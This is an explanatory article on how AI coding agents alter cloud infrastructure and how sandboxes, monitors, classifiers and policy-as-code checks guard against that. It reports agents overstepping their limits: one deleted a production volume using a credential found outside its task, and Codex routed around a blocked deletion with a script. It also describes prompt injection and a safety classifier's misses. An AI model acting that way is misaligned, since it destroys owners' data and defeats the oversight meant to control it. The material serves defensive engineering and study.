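# Sandboxing and runtime monitoring of AI-generated code that modifies infrastructure

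## How AI agents change infrastructure, and how they have destroyed it

In computing, infrastructure means the servers, networks, databases and access permissions on which an application runs. Many companies rent it from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), and they create, alter and delete it by sending requests to the provider over the internet. Engineers have long written programs to send those requests, and AI systems now write such programs too, and often run them. Sandboxing means running a program in an environment that limits what it can reach. Runtime monitoring means recording or checking what the program does while it runs. Both techniques are older than language models, and for much of their history they were used to protect the machine running the program. Infrastructure code usually does its worst damage elsewhere, to the infrastructure that its requests alter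 or delete.

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It requests the use of a tool, receives the result as text, and continues from there. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* contrasts ordinary chatbots, which only exchange text, with agents, which can search files, write code, use login keys and contact outside services. Strictly, the model in an agent also produces only text. The software around it, called the harness, runs the commands and returns their output. Depending on its settings, the harness asks a person for permission before running a command. Claude Code and Cursor, the two products in the cases below, both supply a harness.

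### One request, from prompt to server

Suppose a developer types "add a web server". The harness passes the sentence to the model along with some of the project's files, and the model answers with a tool call that writes a few lines into a file:

```
resource "aws_instance" "web" {
  ami           = "ami-0abc1234"
  instance_type = "t3.small"
}
```

This is infrastructure as code, written in the language of Terraform, a widely used tool from HashiCorp. The first setting picks a disk image and the second picks a machine size. HashiCorp's *What is Infrastructure as Code with Terraform?* explains that the language is declarative, meaning that the file describes the end result and Terraform determines the steps. No machine has been created yet.

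The agent then runs `terraform plan`. Terraform reads the configuration, looks up which real resources it already manages, queries the provider for their current condition, and prints the changes it would make, here one resource to add and none to change or destroy. HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure* stresses that this step changes no real infrastructure. The next command, `terraform apply`, normally makes a fresh plan, displays it, waits for a person to confirm, and carries it out. Anyone who runs the command can turn off the confirmation.

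Terraform carries out a plan by sending requests to the provider's application programming interface (API), the set of operations the provider accepts from other software. HashiCorp's *What is Terraform?* describes the same mechanism for AWS, Google Cloud, Kubernetes, GitHub and many other services. In this example, Terraform calls the AWS API to start a server, and AWS starts one and returns an identifier such as `i-abcd1234`. Terraform writes the identifier into its state file next to the name `aws_instance.web`. HashiCorp's *State* describes how that entry then links the few lines of text to that particular machine.

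Both the power and the danger of Terraform depend on its state file. According to HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*, early prototypes had no state file and relied on labels attached to the resources themselves, which failed because some resources and some providers do not support labels. By default, Terraform stores the file in the folder where someone ran the tool, on one computer. HashiCorp recommends that teams use shared remote storage, with a lock so that two people cannot run Terraform at once.

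A little notation makes the consequences plain. Let D be the set of resources that the configuration declares, and S the set that the state file lists. Ignoring resources that someone has deleted by hand, a plan will

- create whatever is in D and missing from S,
- delete whatever is in S and missing from D,
- update whatever is in both, if its settings differ.

`terraform destroy` treats the configuration as empty, so it deletes every resource listed in the state file. Terraform does not search the account for resources missing from that file. If the state file is empty, Terraform proposes to create everything in the configuration again, even if it is already running. Running `terraform destroy` with the wrong state file deletes the resources listed in that file.

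### Two shorter routes

An agent can also change the same infrastructure without Terraform, for example with a command-line tool built for a single system. For Kubernetes, which runs applications across a cluster of machines, that tool is kubectl. `kubectl create deployment web --image=nginx` starts a web server, and `kubectl delete namespace shop` removes the section of the cluster named `shop` and everything in it. The cluster keeps its own record of what exists, so there is no separate state file to lose. Many commands offer a preview, but an ordinary delete doesn't require anyone to look at one first.

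The other way is a direct API call. Terraform and kubectl both work by sending requests over the network, and any program that can send the same requests can make the same changes, including a general-purpose tool such as curl or a short Python script the agent has just written. The program needs only a network connection and a credential, which is a password, key or token that shows the provider on whose authority the request is made. The provider checks the credential and its permissions, but generally can't tell whether a person, a scheduled job or a language model composed the request.

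The routes differ in how much a reviewer can see before a change is made. Terraform can produce a readable list of intended changes (the section on checking code and plans covers how rules can use this list). A kubectl command at least shows its verb and target. A direct call can be inside a script with any name, and it produces no plan.

### The machine that runs the code and the system that it changes

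Whatever the route, the code runs on a computer, such as a laptop or a rented build server. The kernel, the core of the computer's operating system, controls the hardware and keeps programs separate from each other. To open a file or a network connection, a program must make a request to the kernel, called a system call. A container is a group of processes that the kernel gives only a restricted view of files, other processes and networks. Containers on one machine share its kernel.

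During `terraform apply`, the local kernel handles requests to read files, start a helper program, connect to an internet address and send encrypted data. The infrastructure change itself, such as creating a server or deleting a database, happens in a remote data centre. An agent in a container that hides all of the developer's personal files can therefore still delete the production database if the container holds a working credential and can connect to the cloud provider.

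Some agents damage the machine they run on, and running them in a container is a direct remedy. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports an allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, apparently on the developer's own machine. In the two best-documented infrastructure cases, however, the agents affected remote systems.

### DataTalks.Club: the wrong state file

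Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. Its course platform held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a second website to AWS. He described what happened in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, published in his newsletter, alexeyondata, and added several details in *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, a Rootly interview.

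Grigorev put the new site into the Terraform project that already managed the course platform, so the two could share a private network. He estimated the saving at $5 to $10 a month. Claude Code recommended a separate project, and he overruled it.

At about 10 p.m. the agent ran a plan that listed about a hundred resources to create, where Grigorev expected five or six. He had recently changed laptops, and the state file was still on the old one, not in shared storage as he had assumed, so S was empty while D described the entire platform. He was running Claude Code in a mode that skips permission requests, and the apply step began before he understood why there were so many resources. He stopped it partway, but it had already created some duplicates alongside the originals in the account.

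Grigorev told the agent to find the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those. According to the Rootly interview, he also told it to leave production alone and to show him the list first. While it worked, he fetched an archive of his old Terraform folder from his old laptop and pointed the agent to it for comparison. When the agent unpacked the archive, the old state file replaced the current one, so the state file now listed the production system. Grigorev did not notice the change.

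The agent then proposed finishing the cleanup with `terraform destroy`, on the grounds that Terraform had created these resources and could remove them more cleanly than individual commands. Grigorev found this reasonable and let the agent run the command. It deleted the database, the private network, the cluster that ran the application, the load balancers and the machine he logged in through. It also deleted the database's automatic snapshots, which he had not known it would do.

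Terraform worked as documented. The argument for the destroy command would have been sound if the state file had still been the one that recorded the duplicates. Nobody could have told from the command alone whether it was harmless or ruinous, because that depended on the state file, which does not appear in the command. Terraform's confirmation prompt might have helped, but it was apparently off, since the alexeyondata post refers to an "auto-approve" command. Even with the prompt on, a tired reader at 11 p.m. might have missed the problem. The duplicates and the originals came from one configuration, so many of them probably had identical names in Terraform and differed only in their AWS identifiers.

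Grigorev recovered his data only because AWS had a snapshot that his console did not display. Around midnight he upgraded his support contract, which added about 10% to his AWS bill, and AWS staff found the snapshot. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One restored table had 1,943,200 rows, and he reports no lasting loss of data. He has since kept backups outside Terraform and turned on deletion protection, and he wrote in the newsletter that he would run every destructive action himself.

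Press accounts shorten this sequence of events in ways that change its meaning. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the deletion would not have happened without the old state file. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* reports that Grigorev uploaded the state file and the agent then destroyed everything to prepare for a correct rebuild, wiping both sites. In his own account, the agent unpacked the archive, the purpose was still to remove duplicates, and the only site he names as down is the course platform. The accounts also differ on how far he approved the last command. In the newsletter he did not stop it, while in the interview he describes agreeing with the idea. In either case he knew the command was coming, and he blames himself and the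 process rather than the model.

### PocketOS: a token in an unrelated file

The second case was at PocketOS and did not involve Terraform. PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its data on a volume, a unit of rented disk storage, at the cloud provider Railway. Live Science dates the data loss to 24 April 2026. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the next day. He wrote that the agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and that it was working on a routine task in the staging environment, the copy of a system that developers use for trials.

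The agent encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he did not know that it also gave authority over everything else in the account. The agent used curl to send a single request containing the token, the `volumeDelete` operation and a volume ID, which belonged to the production volume. Railway's API deleted the volume immediately, without asking for confirmation.

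Crane says all this took nine seconds, though he does not say when he started timing. The backups he could see were on the same volume and vanished with it. The newest copy he could restore was three months old, and on Saturday morning his customers had people at the counter whose bookings no longer existed. He spent the day helping his customers rebuild records from payment histories, calendars and emails.

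He wrote all of this before the outcome was known, and several reports leave out the recovery. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that months of data could not be fully recovered, and OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry with a machine-written summary, lists "significant data loss". But Crane posted on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirmed in a company post, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the customer had all its data back. Railway keeps separate off-site copies against disasters such as the loss of a data centre. The deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable in the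 dashboard. So the lasting damage seems to have been the outage and the labour, which were still serious for small firms on a busy Saturday.

Abdelwahab also conceded that volume deletions through the API took effect immediately, while Railway's dashboard delayed them for 48 hours so that users could undo them. Railway has since added the same delay to the API. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the agent bypassed this "soft delete" and misread an instruction to "clean up unused resources". Crane's article mentions no such instruction, and according to Railway, the API that the agent used had no delay to bypass.

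The two companies still disagree about whether Railway offered tokens with narrower permissions. Crane wrote that all Railway tokens carry full power. Abdelwahab replied that this token had the broadest scope available and that others were limited to a workspace, a project or an environment. Both may be partly right. A token limited to staging would presumably have stopped the call, but Abdelwahab listed no ordinary token limited to one kind of operation, such as managing domains.

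The "confession" in Crane's title deserves less weight than the headlines gave it. When Crane asked the agent why it had acted, it wrote that it had guessed and broken its rules. A language model composes such an explanation afterwards, in reply to the question, and the explanation may not reflect what led to the action. The rule quoted in the confession also forbids only destructive commands in git, the program that tracks versions of source code, unless the user asks for them. It does not literally cover a call to delete a storage volume. Crane's broader point does not depend on the confession. A written rule in the model's instructions did not prevent the call, and nothing else blocked it.

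### What there is to guard against

Each agent used an ordinary tool and a credential that the provider accepted, without breaking out of a sandbox or harming the local computer. In both cases, the backups that the owner was counting on were lost along with the data. The two failures need different defences, though, and there is a further danger that neither case involved.

The first kind of failure is a mistake. In the DataTalks.Club case, the agent was carrying out a cleanup that its user wanted and had agreed to, but both were wrong about what the state file contained. A check against mistakes doesn't have to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat it. It needs to show the relevant fact, in this case which resources were about to be deleted, to a person or program that can recognise its significance.

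Actions beyond the request are harder to prevent. The PocketOS agent had a task in staging but ended up with a credential and a target that were not part of that task. An agent may work around a blocked command without any malice, simply because it treats the block as part of the problem to solve. Grigorev repeats a story he saw on Twitter in which the harness stopped OpenAI's agent Codex from running the usual deletion command, and Codex then wrote a Python script that deleted the same files.

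The remaining danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent reads. Agents read a lot of text their users did not write, such as web pages, bug reports, error logs and the documentation of other people's software. The model receives this text in the same stream as the user's request, and may follow a sentence in a bug report as though the user had typed it. Anyone who can write to one of these sources can try to make the agent delete a resource, copy a secret or open a network to outsiders, all with the user's credentials. Attackers can also study the defences and word their instructions to evade them, so a filter that catches nearly all accidental mistakes may do poorly against prompt injection.

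No one knows how often AI agents cause this kind of damage. The programmer Herb Sutter, introducing his *Poll* on harm from AI agents, writes that he regularly hears from people across companies whose agents deleted production data or acted after an explicit instruction to do nothing. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases of damage without an attacker, though Cyera sells data-security products and has an interest in the subject. Neither source gives a rate, because neither counts how many times agents with comparable access did their work without breaking anything. Press reports are also unrepresentative, because they cover only owners willing to describe their own disasters in public. They leave out losses that companies kept quiet and near misses that nobody noticed. The reported cases show what can happen with common tools and valid credentials, but they are little use for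 estimating how often it happens.

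## What counts as a destructive or forbidden action

The deletion at PocketOS removed data, nobody had asked for it, and Crane could not undo it himself. Yet it may not have broken any written rule, because the rule the agent said it had broken covered only git commands. An action can be destructive, irreversible, outside the task's scope or against a policy, and it can have any one of these properties without the other three. A check needs different information to detect each property.

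### Four properties, each on its own

An action is destructive if it removes or disables a resource or data. If a developer asks an agent to delete an unneeded test server, the deletion is destructive even though no rule forbids it and Terraform can rebuild the server from its configuration. A program can often recognise a destructive action from the name of the operation. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, includes a yes-or-no hint that lets a supplier declare whether a tool makes destructive changes or only additive ones. The hint applies to the whole tool, so it can't show which kind of change a particular shell command will make. The protocol's documentation also warns that hints may misdescribe a tool, and that software should never base decisions on hints from an untrusted server.

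An action is irreversible if the owner cannot restore the earlier condition. Changes that only add something can be irreversible too. Suppose a research group asks an agent to publish a data set by opening its storage bucket (a container for files at a cloud provider) to the public. This deletes nothing and breaks no rule. The group can close the bucket again in seconds, but it can't recall the copies that strangers have already downloaded.

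Deletion is sometimes reversible, but the command alone doesn't show when. Grigorev and Crane both got their data back, but only with the provider's help, and at PocketOS the recovery came too late to help customers that Saturday. Reversibility depends on which backups exist, who can reach them, and how long the owner can wait.

An action is outside the task's scope if the user's request neither mentions nor requires it. Suppose an agent issues a new key that nobody asked for and the task doesn't require, switches a program to it, and leaves the old key valid. The agent has removed nothing and broken no rule, and the owner can reverse the change, but it is still out of scope. If the agent then completes the key rotation by retiring the old key, and a forgotten nightly job still depends on that key, the action is also destructive.

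An action violates a policy if it breaks a rule set by someone with authority over the system, whatever the user wants. For example, a developer might ask an agent to make an empty bucket public for an afternoon's test at a company that forbids public buckets. This violates the company's policy even though she requested it, it deletes nothing, and she can close the bucket again without harm.

An agent's "destructive action" usually means that the agent removed or disabled something when the task did not call for it. Crane's case fits this description easily. Grigorev's fits less well because he went along with the destroy command, although he had told the agent to leave production alone and so had not consented to the command's effect.

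### Judging what the user agreed to

Scope may be the hardest of the four properties to check, because it depends on what the user meant. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) describes a setting in which a second model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions before they run and blocks those that go beyond the task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's incident log. One user asked for help to "clean up old branches", and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

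An agent can also take the right kind of action but exceed the scope of the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing data and chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The classifier still let through 17% (about nine) of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or a change to infrastructure, but had misjudged whether something the user said amounted to consent. This finding rests on only a handful of cases.

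The classifier's default list has more than twenty block rules, which Anthropic groups in a way that doesn't match the four properties. One group contains both the mass deletion of cloud storage and the sending of internal data to outsiders, which have little in common except that they are hard to undo. Another covers actions that weaken security, such as turning off logging. In later work, Anthropic separated harm from consent by having a model grade flagged sessions on two scales from 0 to 10. On the harm scale, overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The other scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A production deletion that the user plainly requested can therefore score high on harm without counting as overreach.

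### What it takes to decide whether a rule has been broken

Many software projects keep their rules for agents in a text file named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the harness supplies to the model. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied these files in 64 popular public GitHub repositories for *ActPlane*, a paper that mainly presents an engine for enforcing such rules in the kernel. They divided the files into 2,116 statements and classed 1,361 (64%) as policies, meaning statements that require, forbid or set a condition on something the agent does. Most of the others described the project, such as its programming language.

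They then sorted the policies by what a checker would need to decide whether each one had been violated. An event here means a single command, file access or network connection.

| What decides the policy | Share of the 1,361 | Example from the study | Comparable infrastructure rule (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contents of a file | 38% | "Prefer const over let." | No configuration file may define a public bucket |
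| One event | 29% | "Never push to main directly." | Never run `terraform destroy` |
| The order of several events, or the flow of data between them | 16% | "Run the full test suite before committing." | Apply only a plan that a person has approved |
| Meaning alone | 17% | "Always explain your reasoning before changes." | Explain the risks of a change in plain language |

To enforce a rule about several events, a checker must keep a record of earlier ones. When the agent tries to commit its code, for example, the record must show whether the tests ran and passed, and whether anyone has edited the code since. Only 16% of the policies were of this kind, but 81% of the repositories had at least one.

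A program could in principle check 1,127 of the 1,361 policies; the rest depend on meaning alone. Zheng and colleagues found that only 26.4% of those 1,127 specified every command and path the checker would need. Another 64.2% required knowledge of the project, such as which command runs "the full test suite", and the remaining 9.4% depended on the current task, as in "Do not update dependencies without approval." Somebody could therefore turn only about 300 of the policies into fixed rules without reading anything else. Policies about several events had the highest share of any type that needed context from outside the rule, at 95%.

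One example in the paper, from a Cloudflare project, concerns cloud storage. The explanation reads: "Never delete R2 data; the mount IS the bucket." R2 is Cloudflare's storage service. The project attaches a bucket to the agent's machine as if it were an ordinary folder, so deleting a file in that folder deletes the stored original. The enforceable version of the rule blocks deletions under a particular path, because a checker couldn't match a command against the words "R2 data" alone.

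The percentages come from coding projects, and the sample favoured projects that build AI agents. They may not hold for an operations team, which would presumably have fewer rules about coding style and more about approvals and named environments. Language models extracted and labelled the statements, and people checked a sample of 100. The counts also don't measure importance, since a rule that protects a database counts the same as one about variable names. The dependence on context seems likely to carry over, however, since a rule such as "Never delete the production database" doesn't identify a database.

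### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

A monitor cannot enforce some rules even after someone has filled in all the names. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out a limit for monitors that observe a program's steps and can only stop the program when its next step would break the rule. This class includes firewalls and most operating-system access controls, but not tools that analyse a program's text in advance, because those tools can draw conclusions about all the ways the program might run.

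Call one complete sequence of steps a run, and write OK(r) if run r complies with the rule. Schneider's argument has three premises.

1. The monitor observes one run at a time. An enforceable rule must therefore be one that each run passes or fails by itself: the system complies exactly when OK(r) holds for every run r that it can produce.
2. The monitor has no information about the future. If a finite beginning p fails, then p followed by anything must also fail. A monitor can't let p through in the hope that a later step will repair it, because the program might end before that step.
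3. The monitor must intervene at some definite point. If a run r fails, perhaps an endless one, then some finite beginning of r must already fail.

A rule that meets all three conditions is called a safety property, a requirement that some bad thing never happens. Every violation has an identifiable step after which nothing can make the run compliant. Schneider concluded that monitors of this class can enforce only safety properties.

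The first premise rules out strict control of information. Whether a public status page reveals anything about customers depends partly on what it would have displayed if the customers had been different, and a single run doesn't show that. A monitor can enforce a stricter policy instead. Schneider's example is a monitor with two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", which stops any attempt to send a message in the second state. This prevents the leak but also stops harmless messages. Zheng and colleagues collected a policy that could be enforced the same way, "Data read from .env must not reach the network", since a .env file typically holds passwords and keys.

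"Never delete the production database" passes all three tests. The deletion is the bad step, no later step makes the run compliant, and a monitor can stop the program just before the deletion. In practice, the hard part is defining "delete". Schneider warns that there may be many ways to perform a forbidden operation, some of them obscure, and that a monitor's definition has to include them all. A database can be deleted by a command to the database itself, by `terraform destroy`, or, as at PocketOS, by removing the disk volume underneath it. The monitor also has to act before the request leaves the machine, because killing the program afterward does not cancel a deletion that the provider has already accepted.

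A monitor can't enforce the rule "every server is eventually patched" by stopping the program. If it stops a run while one server still lacks its security update, it may cut off a run that was about to comply, which contradicts the second premise. If it waits for the update, it never stops a run in which the update never comes, which contradicts the third premise. Stopping the program would also be a poor response, because a stopped program installs no updates. Schneider gives the similar example of a shop, where a monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except deliver once a customer has paid, but can't make the seller deliver.

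Even with a deadline, a rule such as "every server is patched within 30 days" can't be enforced by a monitor. It is a safety property, since the violation happens at a definite moment, but the violation occurs because time passes, which a monitor can't stop. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) accounts for this by separating the actions that a monitor can prevent from those that it can only observe, such as clock ticks and failures. Under its definition, a rule is enforceable only if every violation depends on an action that the monitor can prevent. One of its examples forbids logins for three units of time after a failure. The monitor can't prevent the failure or speed up the clock, but it can refuse the login. A similar rule for servers would be "no new software goes onto a server that has been unpatched for 30 days". A monitor can enforce this rule,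 which gives people a reason to install the patch but doesn't guarantee that they will.

The rule "keep two of three nodes running", where a node is a machine in a cluster, has the same problem, though less obviously. It is easy to identify when the rule is broken, because the number of running nodes falls from two to one. A monitor can refuse an agent's request to shut down one of the last two running nodes, but it can't stop a node from failing because its power supply burns out.

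Kubernetes has a version of this rule for pods, the groups of containers in which it runs an application. A team sets a disruption budget, for example that at least four of five pods must stay up, and the cluster allows one voluntary eviction but not two. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the budget does not guarantee that number, because a machine may fail when the application is already at its minimum. Kubernetes still counts such failures against the budget, so a crash can cause the cluster to refuse an eviction it would otherwise have allowed. The enforceable rule is therefore narrower than the original and forbids only deliberately taking down a pod when too few would remain.

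Making a rule stricter can also block acceptable actions. Schneider observes that a monitor for a stricter rule automatically enforces every looser rule that follows from it, but also stops runs that were acceptable. In Kubernetes, a team can set a disruption budget that permits no evictions. If an administrator tries to empty a machine for maintenance, the operation never finishes.

### Monitors that delay or add actions

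Schneider's limit applies to monitors that can only stop the program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker showed in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) that a monitor can enforce more rules if it can also hold back the program's actions and insert its own. They required that everything the monitor lets out comply with the rule, and that the monitor not alter runs that would have complied anyway.

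A monitor can enforce some rules that aren't safety properties by delaying actions. It accepts each action from the program, reports that the action has been carried out, and keeps it in a queue. Once the queued sequence complies with the rule, the monitor releases all of it. For example, a rule might require a program that does anything to eventually write an audit entry. This isn't a safety property, because a late entry still satisfies the rule. The monitor can enforce it by queuing every action until the audit entry appears. If the entry never comes, the actions never take effect. The same method works for any rule about complete transactions. For instance, a monitor could hold a batch of firewall changes until the agent has supplied the last change and a reason for the whole batch.

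The patching rule remains difficult even for this kind of monitor. Ligatti and colleagues consider a similar requirement, that a program must eventually close every resource it opens, and found that their monitor could enforce it only where there is a single resource. With two or more, the program can keep opening a new resource before it closes the previous one. Every resource is eventually closed, but they are never all closed at once, so the monitor has no compliant point at which to release its queue. A company that always starts a new server before it has patched the previous one produces the same pattern. A practical monitor could patch each server as soon as it starts, which would serve most companies well. But it would be enforcing a stricter rule than the written one, and it would interfere with teams that had planned to patch at the weekend.

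The more serious limitation for infrastructure, which Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge, is that a monitor can't pretend to carry out an action that needs an outside system. In their example, a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the program to receive the reply, and only then block the email. Cloud API calls often have the same problem. When an agent asks AWS to start a server, its next step may need the identifier that AWS returns, but a monitor that has queued the request has no real identifier to give. The monitor may also lack the credentials to insert a call of its own.

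Terraform avoids part of this problem by working out its changes before making any. Its plan is in effect a queue that a person or program can inspect, with blanks for values that only the provider can supply. The provider is the outside system, so it has more options than a monitor on the agent's machine. It can accept a deletion and carry it out later, as Railway now does.

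## Checking the code, the plan or the command before it runs

A static check examines text without running it. For infrastructure, the text can be a configuration file, the plan Terraform generates from that file, or a command an agent is about to run. If the check rejects the text, there are no changes to undo. But the effect may depend on something outside the text, as the effect of `terraform destroy` depended on the contents of Grigorev's state file.

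### Configuration files

The most basic check compares a file with a schema, which lists the settings each type of resource accepts, which of them are required, and the kind of value each takes. Terraform gets the schema from the provider's plug-in, and `terraform validate` applies it. If an agent writes `machine_size` instead of `instance_type`, the command reports an unsupported argument. But it accepts any value of the right kind, including one that lets anyone on the internet reach a database.

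Scanners such as Checkov and Trivy (the successor to tfsec) look for files that are valid but unsafe. A typical rule names a type of resource, a setting, and the values that pass. Chauhan (2026), in *IaC-Guard-V*, gives the example of a Checkov rule, CKV_AWS_8, for launch configurations, which are templates from which AWS starts servers. The rule requires encrypted disks, and a file like this one fails it:

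```
resource "aws_launch_configuration" "workers" {
  associate_public_ip_address = true
  instance_type               = "t3.small"
  image_id                    = "ami-0abc1234"
}
```

The file fails only because it lacks a `root_block_device` block containing `encrypted = true`. Some Checkov rules examine several resources together, for instance to see whether one refers to another that protects it. Cruder rules match characters and can raise false alarms. *GENSIAC* (Li, Grella and colleagues, 2025) mentions a scanner that can mistake the number 000000000 for 0.0.0.0, the address that stands for the whole internet.

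Similar tools exist for the scripts that agents write in general-purpose languages. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) describes CodeShield, a checker from Meta that applies pattern rules to model-written code in eight languages. In the paper's example, CodeShield rejects a database query that includes unchecked user input, and the agent has to rewrite it. Rules like this find known coding mistakes, but a short script that deletes a production database through AWS's official Python library may not contain any, so the rules could miss it.

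Scanners have the same trouble with deletions in Terraform. If an agent removes the block that declares a database, the rest of the file may pass every rule, and Terraform will delete the database at the next apply. `terraform destroy` doesn't change the configuration, so a scan of Grigorev's files just before the deletion would have given the same result as a scan the day before.

Following a scanner's advice can be destructive. AWS's relational database service can turn on storage encryption only when it creates a database. If an agent changes `storage_encrypted` from false to true to satisfy a scanner, Terraform will plan to delete the database and create a new one. The edited file scores better on the scan, but the deletion appears only in the plan.

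### What models get wrong in configuration files

IaC-Eval is a benchmark of 458 tasks in which a model writes Terraform code from a description in plain English. An answer succeeds if Terraform accepts it and a policy script written for that task finds the resources and settings described. Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025), in *IaC Generation with LLMs*, found that only 59% of the benchmark's reference answers passed `terraform plan`, and that 117 of the policy scripts contained errors or were so strict that they rejected valid alternatives.

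On the corrected benchmark, Terraform accepted 170 of the 458 answers (37.1%) from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and 124 of those (27.1% of the total) also did what the description asked. The rejected answers produced 774 error messages, 94.5% of them for schema violations, most often a setting that doesn't exist. Such mistakes do little harm because Terraform stops before it changes anything. The 46 answers that Terraform accepted but that didn't do what the description asked are more worrying. They omitted a necessary resource, used an unsuitable or outdated one, or configured the right one wrongly.

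Models write much better infrastructure code when they have better information and their work is checked repeatedly. When Nekrasov and colleagues gave GPT-4o relevant provider documentation, 75.3% of its answers were valid and 62.6% succeeded overall, according to their abstract (their introduction gives 60.4%). *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (Khan, Wasif and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that returns errors from validation, policy checks, scanners and trial deployments to the model for repair. GPT-5 scored 74.02 on IaC-Eval with this system, against 54.90 when it could only look up reference material. Without feedback from trial deployments, the score fell to 56.93. These results came out two months before the corrected benchmark, so they aren't comparable with the figures for GPT-4o.

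Chauhan tested whether models can repair the faults that the scanner Checkov finds. The test set had 70 faulty files from Checkov's test suite, 50 for Terraform and 20 for Kubernetes, and each file broke a different rule. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick each attempted every file under three prompting methods, for 630 runs in total. A repair counted as verified if the file still parsed, the original finding was gone, and Checkov reported no new kind of problem.

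All the Terraform repairs parsed, but only 32% to 50% of single attempts passed verification, depending on the model and prompt. For a launch configuration like the one above, Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned off the public address, which looks like a security improvement, but didn't fix the reported fault, an unencrypted disk. When Chauhan gave the models the scanner's output and up to two more attempts, the share that passed rose to between 68% and 92%. The rate rose from 17% to 94% for resources exposed to the public, but only from 33% to 47% for insecure default settings.

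The same scanner, Checkov, supplied the feedback and judged the result, so the higher figures show only that models can learn to satisfy Checkov, which may not make the infrastructure safe. The three tests also don't rule out repairs that remove the faulty resource from the file, which would cause Terraform to delete that resource on a live system.

Li and colleagues tried to build the scanner's knowledge into the model. They assembled a training set of examples with the weaknesses pointed out, and tested models on 148 scripts containing 229 weaknesses of nine types, such as passwords written in plain text. They measured the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the weaknesses and raises few false alarms. Training raised the score of CodeLlama, an open model from 2023, from 0.303 to as much as 0.858. The March 2023 version of GPT-4, without this training,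 reached at most 0.592. These models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. Models asked only to write a script rarely mentioned its weaknesses, and this finding may hold for longer.

All of these tests use new or isolated files rather than a running system with data in it, so they can't show how often a model's edit would delete something.

### Plans and policy as code

A plan does show deletions. Terraform can save a plan and convert it to JSON, a text format that other programs can easily read. As HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview* explains, the result contains the earlier state, the configuration, and a list called `resource_changes` with the actions planned for each resource. Here is an invented plan, cut down to the essential fields:

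```
"resource_changes": [
  { "address": "aws_s3_bucket.reports",
    "type": "aws_s3_bucket",
    "change": { "actions": ["create"] } },
  { "address": "aws_instance.web",
    "type": "aws_instance",
    "change": { "actions": ["delete", "create"] } },
  { "address": "aws_db_instance.orders",
    "type": "aws_db_instance",
    "change": { "actions": ["delete"] } }
]
```

Terraform would create a storage bucket, replace a web server and delete a database. It writes a replacement as a deletion and a creation because some settings, such as a server's disk image, can't be changed on an existing resource.

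Policy as code means writing an organisation's rules as programs that check such data automatically. Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a widely used open-source engine for this, and its rule language is called Rego. The following rule rejects database deletions:

```
package terraform

deny contains msg if {
  some r in input.resource_changes
  r.type == "aws_db_instance"
  "delete" in r.change.actions
  msg := sprintf("%s: database deletion", [r.address])
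}
```

OPA checks each resource in the plan and adds a message to the `deny` list if the resource has the type `aws_db_instance` and has "delete" among its actions.

| Resource | Planned actions | Is it a database? | Is "delete" among the actions? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `aws_s3_bucket.reports` | create | no | no | accepted |
| `aws_instance.web` | delete, create | no | yes | accepted |
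| `aws_db_instance.orders` | delete | yes | yes | rejected |

OPA only returns the list. Other software has to act on it, normally by refusing the whole plan if the list has any entries.

If an agent turns on encryption for an existing database, the planned actions are a deletion and a creation, and this rule rejects them. A check for resources whose *only* action is "delete" would allow the replacement, and the data would be lost. The rule also covers only one resource type. Terraform uses other type names for other AWS databases, such as `aws_rds_cluster` and `aws_dynamodb_table`, and a complete rule would have to list them all, as Schneider warned.

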